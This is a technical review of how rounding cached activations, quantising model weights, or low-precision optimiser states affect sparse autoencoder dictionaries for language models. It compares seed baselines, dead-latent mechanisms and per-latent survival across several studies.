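Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, each trained with a different seed, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

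Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. If a latent like this were missing from a dictionary trained on a rounded cache, rounding might not be the cause.

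The baseline also depends on the training setup. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs. So anyone testing a rounded cache should measure the baseline with the same model, layer, dictionary size and number of tokens. Suppose two unrounded runs with different seeds share 42% of their latents. If a rounded and an unrounded run, also with different seeds, share 41%, there is little sign that rounding changed the features. A drop to 25% would be strong evidence that it did. chanind-goodfire made the same kind of comparison with benchmark scores, comparing the effect of each precision recipe with the spread between full-precision runs that differed only in seed.

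Using the same seed for both runs would make the comparison more sensitive, but the result would need a different baseline, because two dictionaries that start from the same weights may look alike partly for that reason. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains why another group found so many matching latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

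The measured overlap between SAEs also depends on which latents are compared. Delisle and Tan used a looser rule, counting a latent as shared if its decoder similarity with any latent in the other SAE was at least 0.7. In five models whose activations have one dominant direction, 47% to 63% of all latents were shared between seeds. Among the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, only 5% to 11% were shared. A researcher who inspected only these 50 after switching to a rounded cache would find nearly all of them replaced, and could easily blame the rounding.

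They attribute this mostly to the dominant direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it with one latent or with several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel, and the loss doesn't favour either solution. Different seeds therefore lead to different sets of latents. A small rounding error might also change which set training produces, without removing any information about the text.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. A small penalty on the sum of activations had a similar effect, raising the proportion in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9% while changing sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Either method would make a test of rounded caches much more informative, because few of the important latents would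 change by chance.

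## Does low precision cause dead latents, and do the usual tests notice damage?

Nobody appears to have counted dead latents in dictionaries trained on rounded and unrounded copies of the same activations. Research on why latents die suggests that 8-bit rounding should rarely cause dead latents unless the rounding step is very coarse. Two experiments that used low precision elsewhere, in the language model and in the dictionary's trainer, show that a score can stay the same or improve while the dictionary gets much worse.

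### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts a latent's encoder weights only through the tokens on which the latent is active. If a latent is zero on every token, slightly different weights would still give zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two ways to get stuck. A latent's encoder value can be negative on every token, in which case ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it. Or the value can be positive but never among the k largest, in which case TopK removes it. Many latents are in one of these states before training begins. If μ is the average activation, a latent with encoder weights w has the value

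w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate starts at −10 and stays below zero on every token. With a weight of +0.01, it is active on every token.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this problem by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random starting weights and a check of 100,000 tokens, they derive

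share never above zero ≈ Φ(−4.26 / γ)

share never among the top k ≈ Φ(t − 4.26 / γ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and t depends on k and the dictionary size (t = 2.42 for k = 64 and 8,192 latents). At γ = 5, the formulas give 20% and 94%. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two measured shares.

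Many of these latents recover during training. Those that lose the TopK competition typically recover within about 200,000 steps, as the winning latents shrink, but those stuck below zero recover only once the SAE's bias learns μ. On synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but the same design left 72% of latents dead on the protein model AlphaFold3. Rounding would have to change a language model's activations considerably to leave that many latents dead.

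### The usual remedies

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, called AuxK, uses the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The dead latents with the highest encoder values, typically 512 of them, produce a reconstruction ê of that error, and training adds a small multiple (typically 1/32) of

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

to the main loss. This gives dead latents a gradient and adds about 10% to the compute. Another method, resampling, resets dead latents from time to time. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that points each dead latent towards the token with the largest error in the current batch.

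AuxK doesn't directly help latents with negative values, because it applies ReLU before computing ê. Starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the data, which removes the constant term, works for these latents. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

Simon and colleagues recommend setting the bias to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, because a few tokens with huge activations can pull the mean far from the rest. At one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents started dead without centring, 89% when the bias was set to the mean, and none when it was set to the geometric median.

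### What a rounded cache could add

Rounding can raise γ by deleting the variation between tokens while leaving a large constant coordinate intact. Simon and colleagues shrank σ in synthetic data while holding μ fixed, and more latents died, just as they did when μ grew.

The earlier example of 2,304 ordinary coordinates and an outlier of 60 shows how much this depends on the step. Suppose the outlier has the same value on every token and each token has its own scale:

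| Stored copy | Length of σ | γ | Predicted share never above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 1.25 | 0.03% |
| int8 | 48.4 | 1.24 | 0.03% |
| int4 | 1.7 | 34 | 45% |

At 8 bits almost nothing changes. At 4 bits the rounding step is 8.6, so nearly every ordinary coordinate rounds to zero and μ makes up most of what remains. The formula's 45% is somewhat too high, and a direct estimate gives about a third. The formula assumes bell-shaped variation, but the few values that don't round to zero at 4 bits are large spikes.

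Centring the bias would revive these latents but wouldn't restore the deleted values. A dictionary trained on this cache could therefore have few dead latents even though the cache contains almost nothing to learn from.

Deleting weak directions could also kill latents by concentrating the variance in fewer directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this concentration by the effective rank,

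effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the p are the singular values of the centred activations (their spread along each principal direction), divided by their sum. If the spread is equal in all directions, the effective rank equals the width. They trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, the results were:

| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead latents | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead latents |
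|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

Wang and colleagues left open whether low rank causes latents to die. Simon and colleagues have since tested for a causal link at the start of training. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents started dead even after centring. The share of dead latents fell steadily to zero as the team gradually evened out the variance across directions.

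Coarse rounding could push activations towards low rank. If a cache stores the same 90% of coordinates as zero on every token, its effective rank can't exceed a tenth of the width. Mild rounding should do the reverse, because independent noise adds the same variance to every direction, which makes the most difference to the weakest ones. In the attention outputs that Wang and colleagues studied, a quarter of the directions had a spread below 1% of the largest. Rounding noise there might reduce the number of dead latents, but the extra live latents would respond partly to noise.

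AuxK and resampling could make this worse. Both train dead latents on what the SAE has failed to reconstruct, which in a rounded cache includes any rounding errors that repeat. Resampling towards the largest reconstruction error would favour tokens with large outliers, which also have the largest rounding errors when each token has its own scale.

Rounding can also change the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. If small values holding 20% of the squared length become zero, latents have less error to remove but the penalty for each active latent stays the same, which has roughly the same effect as raising the penalty by 25%. Too high a penalty kills latents. Simon and colleagues found that a strong sparsity penalty left about 80% of latents dead in an SAE that had started with no dead latents. TopK has no such penalty, and multiplying an activation by a constant doesn't change which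 latents rank highest.

Outliers take up latents even without rounding. Gao and colleagues found that in SAEs for GPT-2 small, the three most frequently active latents always included one for the first token position. It was active on about 30% of tokens, but its large values, mostly between 14.6 and 14.8, occurred only at the first token. The smaller values elsewhere looked meaningless. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, error in the remaining directions fell by up to 34% at the same sparsity. Because coarse integer rounding preserves the outliers, it would presumably cause even more latents to represent them.

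### What a count of dead latents can miss

Wang and colleagues' results also show how little reconstruction error says about dead latents. In another set of runs on layer 15, with an L0 of 50, they compared three ways of training the same SAE on attention outputs:

| Training method | Dead latents, out of 32,768 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| With AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
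| Latents started in the strongest directions | 4 | 0.317 |

Nearly half of the latents in the standard dictionary were dead, yet reviving them reduced the error by only 0.012 to 0.017. So if rounding cached activations caused thousands of latents to die, the reconstruction score might barely change.

The number of dead latents depends on the training settings. For the attention output at layer 15, 80% of latents were dead at an L0 of 32 and 26% at an L0 of 128. *SynthSAEBench* also reports more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss. Counts from two caches are therefore comparable only if the SAEs have the same size and L0.

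### A 4-bit model with a good score

In a small informal experiment, a researcher trained SAEs on gelu-2l, a two-layer language model, and on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of it. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the MLP had neurons. The experiment quantised the model itself rather than cached activations.

On the original model, the reconstruction score passed 90% within the first 5% of training, when about a fifth of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 100,000. The number of these rare latents then fell in sudden steps until training had used 40% to 50% of the data. The reconstruction and sparsity losses changed little during this period, so anyone watching only the losses would have thought that training had finished early.

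| Model version | Reconstruction | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Slightly worse than the original | Slightly fewer active |
| 4-bit | High score, much lower loss | More than 80% active on fewer than one token in 100,000 |

The 4-bit SAE's excellent scores were misleading. The reconstruction score compares the model's predictions before and after the SAE's output replaces its activations, and the 4-bit model's predictions were already so poor that the SAE could hardly make them worse. The model's activations were also easy to reconstruct, because the same small set of latents was active on every example.

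Testing an SAE on its own rounded cache could be similarly misleading. Comparing predictions with those of the original model would reveal the problem in both cases.

The 8-bit result is only weak evidence that 8 bits are safe, because the model is tiny and the experiment doesn't show how much the number of active latents varies between seeds.

### Eleven ways to round the trainer

The most thorough test of low precision in SAE training is chanind-goodfire's comparison of 72 matched SAEs trained with eleven precision recipes. The training data were residual stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, an average of 100 active per token, and 500 million training tokens.

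Lower precision was meant to save memory. In an SAE with 262,144 latents, using 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimiser averages reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and made each training step 1.4 times as fast. Also recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them let an SAE with just over a million latents fit on one GPU. That SAE trained for only 200 steps, so its quality after full training is unknown.

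The main quality test was probing, which measures how well one, two or five latents can predict a label. It covered 113 tasks, and 0.5 is the score for guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average change from full precision:

| Recipe | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 weights | −0.0010 | +0.0009 |
| int8 optimiser averages | −0.0027 | −0.0015 |
| int4 optimiser averages | −0.0055 | −0.0082 |
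| *Spread between full-precision seeds* | *0.0056* | *0.0040* |

Only the int4 recipe was significantly worse. On Gemma, its loss was no larger than the spread between seeds, so the evidence for a decline there is that scores fell consistently across tasks. The int8 losses were too small for this test to detect. Two runs with identical settings had probe scores that differed by 0.0084, though their explained variance differed by only about 0.0001, so most of the variation came from fitting the probes.

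A second test, RAVEL, checks whether changing an SAE's latents changes one attribute in the model's output without disturbing others. On Gemma, the average results for full precision and int8 did not differ reliably. Scores for automatically written descriptions of latents were also similar, ranging from 0.860 to 0.889 across the eight SAEs tested. Explained variance fell only from 0.815 to 0.806.

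By these measures, int8 optimiser averages cost almost nothing. The picture changed completely when chanind-goodfire tested the Gemma SAEs on the first token of each sequence, which the training data had left out:

| What the recipe stores or computes in low precision | Error on first tokens, relative to full precision | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| fp8 matrix multiplications, one scale per tensor | 0.98 | 1 |
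| bfloat16 weights | 0.99 | 1 |
| fp8 matrix multiplications, one scale per row | 1.03 | 1 |
| The same, with gradients in higher precision | 1.05 | 1 |
| bfloat16 weights and optimiser averages | 1.22 | 1 |
| bfloat16 weights, int8 averages with stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 |
| bfloat16 weights, int8 averages | 23.5 | 3 |
| bfloat16 weights, int4 averages | 24.4 | 3 |
| fp8 matrix multiplications, int8 averages | 30.9 | 3 |
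| bfloat16 weights, fp8 averages | 65.7 | 3 |

Low-precision weights and matrix multiplications did almost no harm. Storing the optimiser's averages in 8 bits or fewer multiplied the error by at least 23, unless the trainer used stochastic rounding, which added about 1.6% to the time per step and used no extra memory.

The failure was specific to large activations. First-token activation vectors are about 14 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma and 55 times as long in Qwen. But the int8 recipe raised the error on Qwen's first tokens only 5.6-fold, so length doesn't predict how severe the failure will be. Another class of tokens left out of training had shorter activations than average. On those, every recipe's error stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error, so leaving tokens out of training wasn't enough to cause the failure.

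Increasing the dictionary size from 32,768 to 131,072 latents also raised the full-precision SAE's error on first tokens from 2.8 to 17 times its error on ordinary tokens.

### Why the optimiser's averages are fragile

Adam, the optimiser in these runs, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. At every step, the average moves 0.1% of the way towards the newest value. If the newest value is twice the average, the average should rise by 0.1%. But neighbouring fp8 values are at least 6% apart, so rounding to the nearest one returns the average to its old value each time. Stochastic rounding occasionally moves the average to the next fp8 value, which gives the right movement over time.

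*Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) studies these stale averages in language model training and remedies them by periodically resetting the average of squared gradients. Coarser formats need more frequent resets: every 1,000 steps in bfloat16, every 300 in fp8 and every 200 in a 4-bit format.

This doesn't fully explain why first tokens were affected most. A plausible reason is that faulty updates disturb the SAE's weights in many directions, and training corrects only the directions that appear in its data. First tokens weren't in the data, and their activation vectors are long, which magnifies any error left in the weights.

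### Learned thresholds

In JumpReLU SAEs, low precision disturbed the learned thresholds. With all other settings the same, chanind-goodfire obtained these average numbers of active latents:

| Optimiser averages | L0 |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 |
| int8 | 70 |
| int8 with stochastic rounding | 86 |

The full-precision run was the furthest from the target of 100. Identical settings gave three very different dictionaries, and the difference didn't show in the training loss. Stochastic rounding, which had nearly solved the first-token problem, didn't help here.

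The quantised averages slowed the thresholds down. A threshold moved 1.04 times the learning rate per step with full-precision averages and 0.078 times with int8 averages. In a shorter run, keeping only the thresholds' averages in full precision reduced L0 from 331 to 27, close to the 20 of a run entirely in full precision. The evidence for this explanation comes from one seed.

Changing L0 can change which features the latents represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on synthetic data built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, latents mixed features that tended to occur together, yet the SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 (4.88), so choosing by reconstruction error would have favored the wrong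 dictionary.

A rounded cache could also shift L0, probably downwards, because deleting small values acts like a higher sparsity penalty. Too low an L0 is more harmful than too high an L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, SAEs that started with too high an L0 still learned the right features once it came down to 11, but those that started too low never fully recovered. Matching L0 would be sensible before comparing JumpReLU SAEs trained on rounded and unrounded caches.

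### What carries over to a rounded cache

We can't use the 23-fold error to estimate how much damage an int8 cache would do. A trainer rounds its optimiser averages at every step, and each error feeds into the next update, whereas a cache rounds each activation once. The failing tokens were also absent from the training data. If a cache includes first tokens, the dictionary can learn from them, and integer rounding mostly damages smaller values.

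An average score can miss a large failure on a few unusual inputs. In 1,024-token sequences, first tokens make up 0.1% of the data. If each token's error is measured relative to the length of its activation vector, and first tokens begin with the same relative error as the others, a 23-fold increase in their error raises the average by only about 2%.

Averaging raw squared errors creates the opposite problem, because a few very large tokens can dominate the average. Qwen's first tokens are 55 times as long as ordinary ones, so a single first token holds about three-quarters of the squared length of a 1,024-token sequence. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of an SAE's reconstruction error. Rounding error that damaged all the remaining tokens would barely change such a total. The paper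 therefore excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the median, so its score measures error on ordinary tokens but not on the large ones.

Reporting the two groups separately avoids both problems, though reconstruction error may still mislead for first tokens. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs reconstructed first-token activations unusually well relative to the length of those activations. But at the layers where first-token activations are very large, replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt the model's predictions more at the first position than elsewhere.

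Probing can detect smaller losses if the SAE design gives more consistent results across seeds. With Matryoshka SAEs, the spread between full-precision runs was about a fifth as large, and chanind-goodfire could detect a loss of 0.006 from int8 averages. On the same SAEs, the error on first tokens was 43 times as large as with full precision.

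## Which features are damaged first?

Rounding a model's weights first changes the latents with the weakest activations. How often a latent fires matters much less. The best evidence comes from applying the same dictionary to the original and rounded models, because retraining the dictionary would itself introduce large differences.

### One dictionary, two sets of activations

A frozen-dictionary test runs the same tokens through two versions of a model, encodes both sets of activations with one unchanged dictionary, and compares each latent with itself. It would work just as well on a cache and a rounded copy of it. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measures the agreement for each latent by the Pearson correlation

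c = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are the latent's values on the same token in the original and the altered model, and the sums run over all tokens. The tokens, the dictionary and the layer stay the same, so any difference must come from the altered model. When Duan compared a model with itself, every correlation was 1.

Retraining the SAE makes the comparison much harder. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new SAEs on pruned models, which have some weights set to zero. SAEs that differed only in their seed shared less than 4% of their latents, yet an SAE trained on a lightly pruned model shared 50% to 80% with one trained on the original. Pruning shouldn't make two SAEs more alike than training both on the same model would, so much of this overlap probably comes from a shared seed.

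The frozen test can also miss damage, because a latent whose values all halve still has a correlation of 1. And a low correlation doesn't show whether the model has lost a concept or only moved it to a slightly different direction, where a retrained dictionary could find it.

### Weights at 8 bits and below

Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using a separate step size for each output channel, and left the activations unrounded. Duan then applied released SAEs to the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia, on 200,000 tokens, and at layer 12 of Gemma, on 500,000 tokens. A latent counted as "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9 and as "damaged" if its correlation was below 0.5.

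| Bits per weight | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

Most latents lost at 6 bits are blurred, meaning that they still partly track their original values. Every Gemma latent that did not survive at that width had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 with its original values. If the altered value is the original plus independent noise, the noise's standard deviation is about half the latent's own at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.7 times the latent's own at 0.5.

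The 0.9 cutoff is arbitrary, and the percentages depend heavily on it. For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan also reports survival at other cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Survived |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.1% |
| 0.85 | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 62.4% |
| 0.95 | 44.4% |

There is no such table for Gemma, but its median correlations are 0.971 at 8 bits, 0.950 at 7 and 0.903 at 6. The 6-bit median is almost exactly at the cutoff, so a small change in the cutoff would change whether many latents pass. With a cutoff of 0.95, about half of the latents would fail at 7 bits, instead of 19%. The decline with fewer bits is well supported, but the claim that half of the features are lost at 6 bits depends mostly on the choice of cutoff.

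The choice of text matters far less. Pythia's 6-bit survival rate stayed between 60.7% and 62.8% when the number of tokens ranged from 50,000 to 200,000, and between 63.0% and 64.4% on three random subsets.

### Strong latents outlast weak ones

A latent's peak activation, the largest value it reaches in the original model, is the best single predictor of whether it survives. Duan sorted the latents into four equal groups by peak activation. At 6 bits, survival rose from 5% in the lowest group to 92% in the highest on Gemma, and from 13% to 96% on Pythia.

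A simple model explains this. Suppose a latent has the value a on a share p of the tokens and is zero on the rest, and rounding adds independent noise with standard deviation σ whenever the latent is active. Then

c = 1 / √(1 + σ² / ((1 − p)a²))

With σ = 0.5, a rarely active latent has a correlation of 0.999 if its activation is 10 and 0.89 if its activation is 1.

In the formula, the correlation depends only weakly on firing rate. At an activation of 1, it is 0.89 whether the latent fires on one token in a hundred or one in a thousand, and it drops to 0.82 if the latent fires on half of all tokens. Rarity alone therefore does not make a latent more vulnerable, and in both of Duan's models the share of latents lost rose with firing rate.

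Duan also fitted a regression that predicts survival from four statistics of the original model: rarity, mean activation, peak activation, and the ratio of peak to mean. Given one latent that survived and one that didn't, it ranks the survivor higher 97% of the time on Gemma and 92% on Pythia. Rarity gets the largest weight, which might suggest that being rare helps a latent survive.

But the mean covers all tokens, including those where the latent is zero. If two latents have the same mean and one fires a tenth as often, its activations must be ten times as strong when it does fire. Much of the weight on rarity may therefore reflect how strongly latents fire. The ratio of peak to mean is also calculated from the other two measures, so the individual weights are hard to interpret. Duan likewise warns against treating rarity as the main cause.

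Borobia and colleagues found a larger advantage for rare latents. After they removed the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match in the new SAE, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The shared seed could explain part of this advantage too, because a latent that rarely fires gets few training updates and may stay close to its starting weights, a problem Duan's test doesn't have.

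Neither the formula nor Duan's data covers the rarest latents. The formula assumes that noise never activates a latent that should be inactive, but for a weak, rare latent such false activations can outnumber the real ones. Duan counted only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, which leaves out 56% of the Gemma dictionary and 83% of the Pythia one. The cutoff makes sense because a correlation based on a few dozen activations is unreliable.

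Pruning damages nearly the same latents as rounding. Duan removed 16% to 18% of each model's weights, enough to raise perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. On Gemma, 48.7% of latents fell to 0.9 or below under rounding and 61.4% did under pruning. The reported overlap implies that almost all the latents in the rounding group were also in the pruning group. In both models, the rankings of latents by damage under rounding and under pruning had a correlation of 0.98. Because rounding and pruning disturb a model in such different ways, this agreement supports the explanation based on strength.

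### How perplexity can improve while latents degrade

On Gemma, 7-bit rounding lowered perplexity by 5.6%, which normally indicates a better model, but 18.7% of the latents fell below the cutoff. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% on separate 256-token blocks but fell by 3.5% on overlapping 2,048-token windows.

Perplexity depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so noise can improve it by making an overconfident model less certain. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1% half the time and 90% the other half has a perplexity of 10.5. If noise changes these probabilities to 2% and 80%, perplexity falls to 7.9, although the model now gives a lower probability to the tokens it predicted well. Duan suggests that rounding may act as mild regularisation but doesn't test this.

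The Gemma baseline is a reason for caution because Duan's model had high perplexity even before any rounding, at 458.5 in short blocks and 46.4 in long windows. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for Gemma 2 2B on the same dataset, with a start marker at the beginning of every window.

A missing start marker could explain the difference. In *it looks it do not work as expected , see below*, Sakura77 asked for help with faulty output from Gemma 2 9B. Google staff replied that the model is "very sensitive" to a missing start marker, and adding one fixed the problem. Duan doesn't say whether the input text included one. If it didn't, rounding may have improved a model that was already working badly, and Gemma's survival rates would also have been measured on that badly working model.

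The fall in perplexity at 7 bits recurred in five random samples of text, so chance doesn't explain it, but a faulty baseline could. On Pythia, perplexity rose at every step. The Pythia results still support a weaker version of the claim, because at 7 bits perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of latents fell below the cutoff.

### Two studies that found dictionaries still work

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that dictionaries transfer well to compressed models. They removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda, a pruning method based on the size of each weight and the size of its input. They didn't test quantisation.

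Researchers compared the original SAE with one trained on the pruned Gemma model. On the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. On MLP outputs, the original explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%, but the original did better on all six RAVEL tasks, which test edits to single attributes.

*Understanding the effects of compression* did test quantisation. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applied released SAEs to Gemma 3 models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. The unexplained fraction of the variance barely changed:

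| Model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |

In the post, compression moved the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's own reconstruction error, and the author concludes that the SAE absorbed a real disturbance.

The same check implies that the latents changed. If they had kept their old values, the reconstruction would have stayed the same while the activation changed. The unexplained fraction would then have at least doubled, assuming the change in the activation was unrelated to the SAE's existing error. It rose by less than a tenth, so the latents must have changed with the activations.

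The apparent disagreement with Duan therefore comes mostly from using different metrics. Explained variance measures how well a dictionary can still describe the activations, but that description may have changed, which a per-latent correlation would show. The post's author proposes comparing the features next.

Bit width explains some of the remaining disagreement. At 8 bits the results hardly conflict, since about 99% of Duan's latents survived. At 4 bits, Duan's quantisation method did much more damage than the post's. Duan's raised cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, by 6% on Gemma and 37% on Pythia. The post used NF4, a format that gives each small block of weights its own scale, and cross-entropy rose by only 2.0% and 2.7%.

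The models also differ. Borobia and colleagues found that released SAEs left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 3 1B and 26.7% in Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma 3 figure may be so low because of the masking by a dominant direction that Delisle and Tan described. The score is more informative in Gemma 2 2B, where the pruning method clearly mattered. Pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda raised the unexplained variance to 28.3%, while removing the smallest 30% raised it to 36.9%. Nobody appears to have reported both explained variance and per-latent correlations for the same quantised model, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

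Other summary measures can also miss large changes. Singh and Sajjad found in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation left the number of dead neurons about the same, but this count doesn't show whether the live neurons still respond to the same text. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations. One rounded activation scored 0.916 out of 1 even though the rounding had multiplied the model's perplexity by more than seven million.

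### Restoring latents to their original values

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also applied dictionaries in their single-block test, which rounded activations instead of weights. Rounding with one scale per token gave the dictionary the same kind of error as a cache stored that way would. They trained their own SAEs for Pythia and used released ones for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

The table gives the net change in latent activation, relative to its original scale, and compares rounding with Gaussian noise of the same size.

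| Bits per activation value | Rounding | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.05% | +0.07% |
| 6 | +0.09% | +0.5% |
| 4 | −2.3% | +2.2% |
| 3 | −4.0% | +2.4% |

Coarse rounding weakens latents because it rounds small values to zero. Noise strengthens them on balance because it can activate an inactive latent but can't push one below zero. The tiny net change at 8 bits is reassuring, but individual latents may still have changed, since increases and decreases cancel in the total.

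Rounding damaged latents roughly in proportion to their activity. The most active 1% of latents accounted for 5.7% of the total activation and 5.6% of the damage. This is compatible with Duan's finding that strong latents survive best, because Duan measured survival by correlation with the original activations. A change in activation from 50 to 48 adds more to the total damage than a change from 1 to 0.5, but it affects the latent's correlation with the original much less.

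To see which latents account for the model's loss of accuracy, Sathyanarayanan and Xu chose a set S of latents and compared three versions of the rounded activation. "Keep" left it alone. "Zero" set the chosen latents to zero. "Restore" gave them back their original values:

restored activation = x̃ + Σ (f_j(x) − f_j(x̃)) d_j, summed over the latents j in S

Here x is the original activation, x̃ the rounded one, f_j the value of latent j, and d_j its decoder direction. If S is empty, the result is exactly x̃, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the comparison.

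The table shows perplexity as a multiple of its value under "keep". Numbers below 1 mean that the model recovered.

| Latents in the set | Restore the most damaged | Restore random ones | Zero the most damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.72 |
| 256 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 2.64 |

Restoring the 256 most damaged latents helped more than restoring 2,048 random ones. Setting damaged latents to zero always made the model worse, so even badly damaged latents carried useful information. There is therefore little reason to delete damaged latents found in a rounded cache.

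The most damaged latents are largely the most active ones, and restoring very active latents might help more than restoring random ones, regardless of damage. The result therefore doesn't show that damage makes a latent important. A comparison with equally active but less damaged latents would separate the two explanations. Restoration also needs the original activations, so it can diagnose damage but can't repair a cache whose originals are gone.

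These figures probably describe rounding coarser than 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits raised the median perplexity from 21.6 to 55.1, so even a complete recovery would typically reduce perplexity only to 0.39 times its value with rounding.

Borobia and colleagues measured importance differently, by removing single latents and recording how much the model's predictions changed. Latents with a close match in the pruned model's SAE had almost exactly the same effect as latents without one. But the test also replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which introduced error in both groups, and that error may have been large enough to hide a real difference.

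### From rounded weights to a rounded cache

Duan's survival rates don't apply to a cache with the same number of bits, because errors from rounded weights build up from layer to layer before the activations reach the dictionary. In Pythia with 6-bit weights, 99.95% of latents survived at layer 2 but only 62.4% at layer 4. If the errors behave like independent noise, the median correlations of 0.994 and 0.940 imply that the noise variance grew about elevenfold relative to the signal between those layers.

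Rounding cached activations changes only the record of the computation, so the errors can't build up from layer to layer as they can in a quantised model. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) divides the failures of quantised models into the two types in its title, and only the first, signal degradation, can occur in a cache.

Rounding error that behaves like noise should damage latents in the same order as other noise, because noise obscures a latent's signal in the same way whatever its source. In the earlier example of an 8-bit cache with an outlier of 60, the noise along a latent's direction had a standard deviation of 0.136. By the formula above, a latent with an activation of 5 would have a correlation above 0.999. Only latents with activations below about 0.28 would fall under 0.9, not counting false activations. Blurring should also come before outright loss, as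 it did in Duan's test.

Peak activation could become a poor predictor of which latents survive when the step is so coarse that most values become zero. A latent with an activation of 50, spread evenly over 2,304 coordinates, adds about 1 to each. With the outlier of 600, the step was 4.7 and every value below 2.4 became zero, so most of even this very strong latent could disappear.

Duan's finding about rarity applies only partly here, because it concerns latents that a dictionary has already learned, while a cache supplies the data the dictionary learns from. The noise argument suggests that strong, rare latents should still form, but experiments with a frozen dictionary can't test that.

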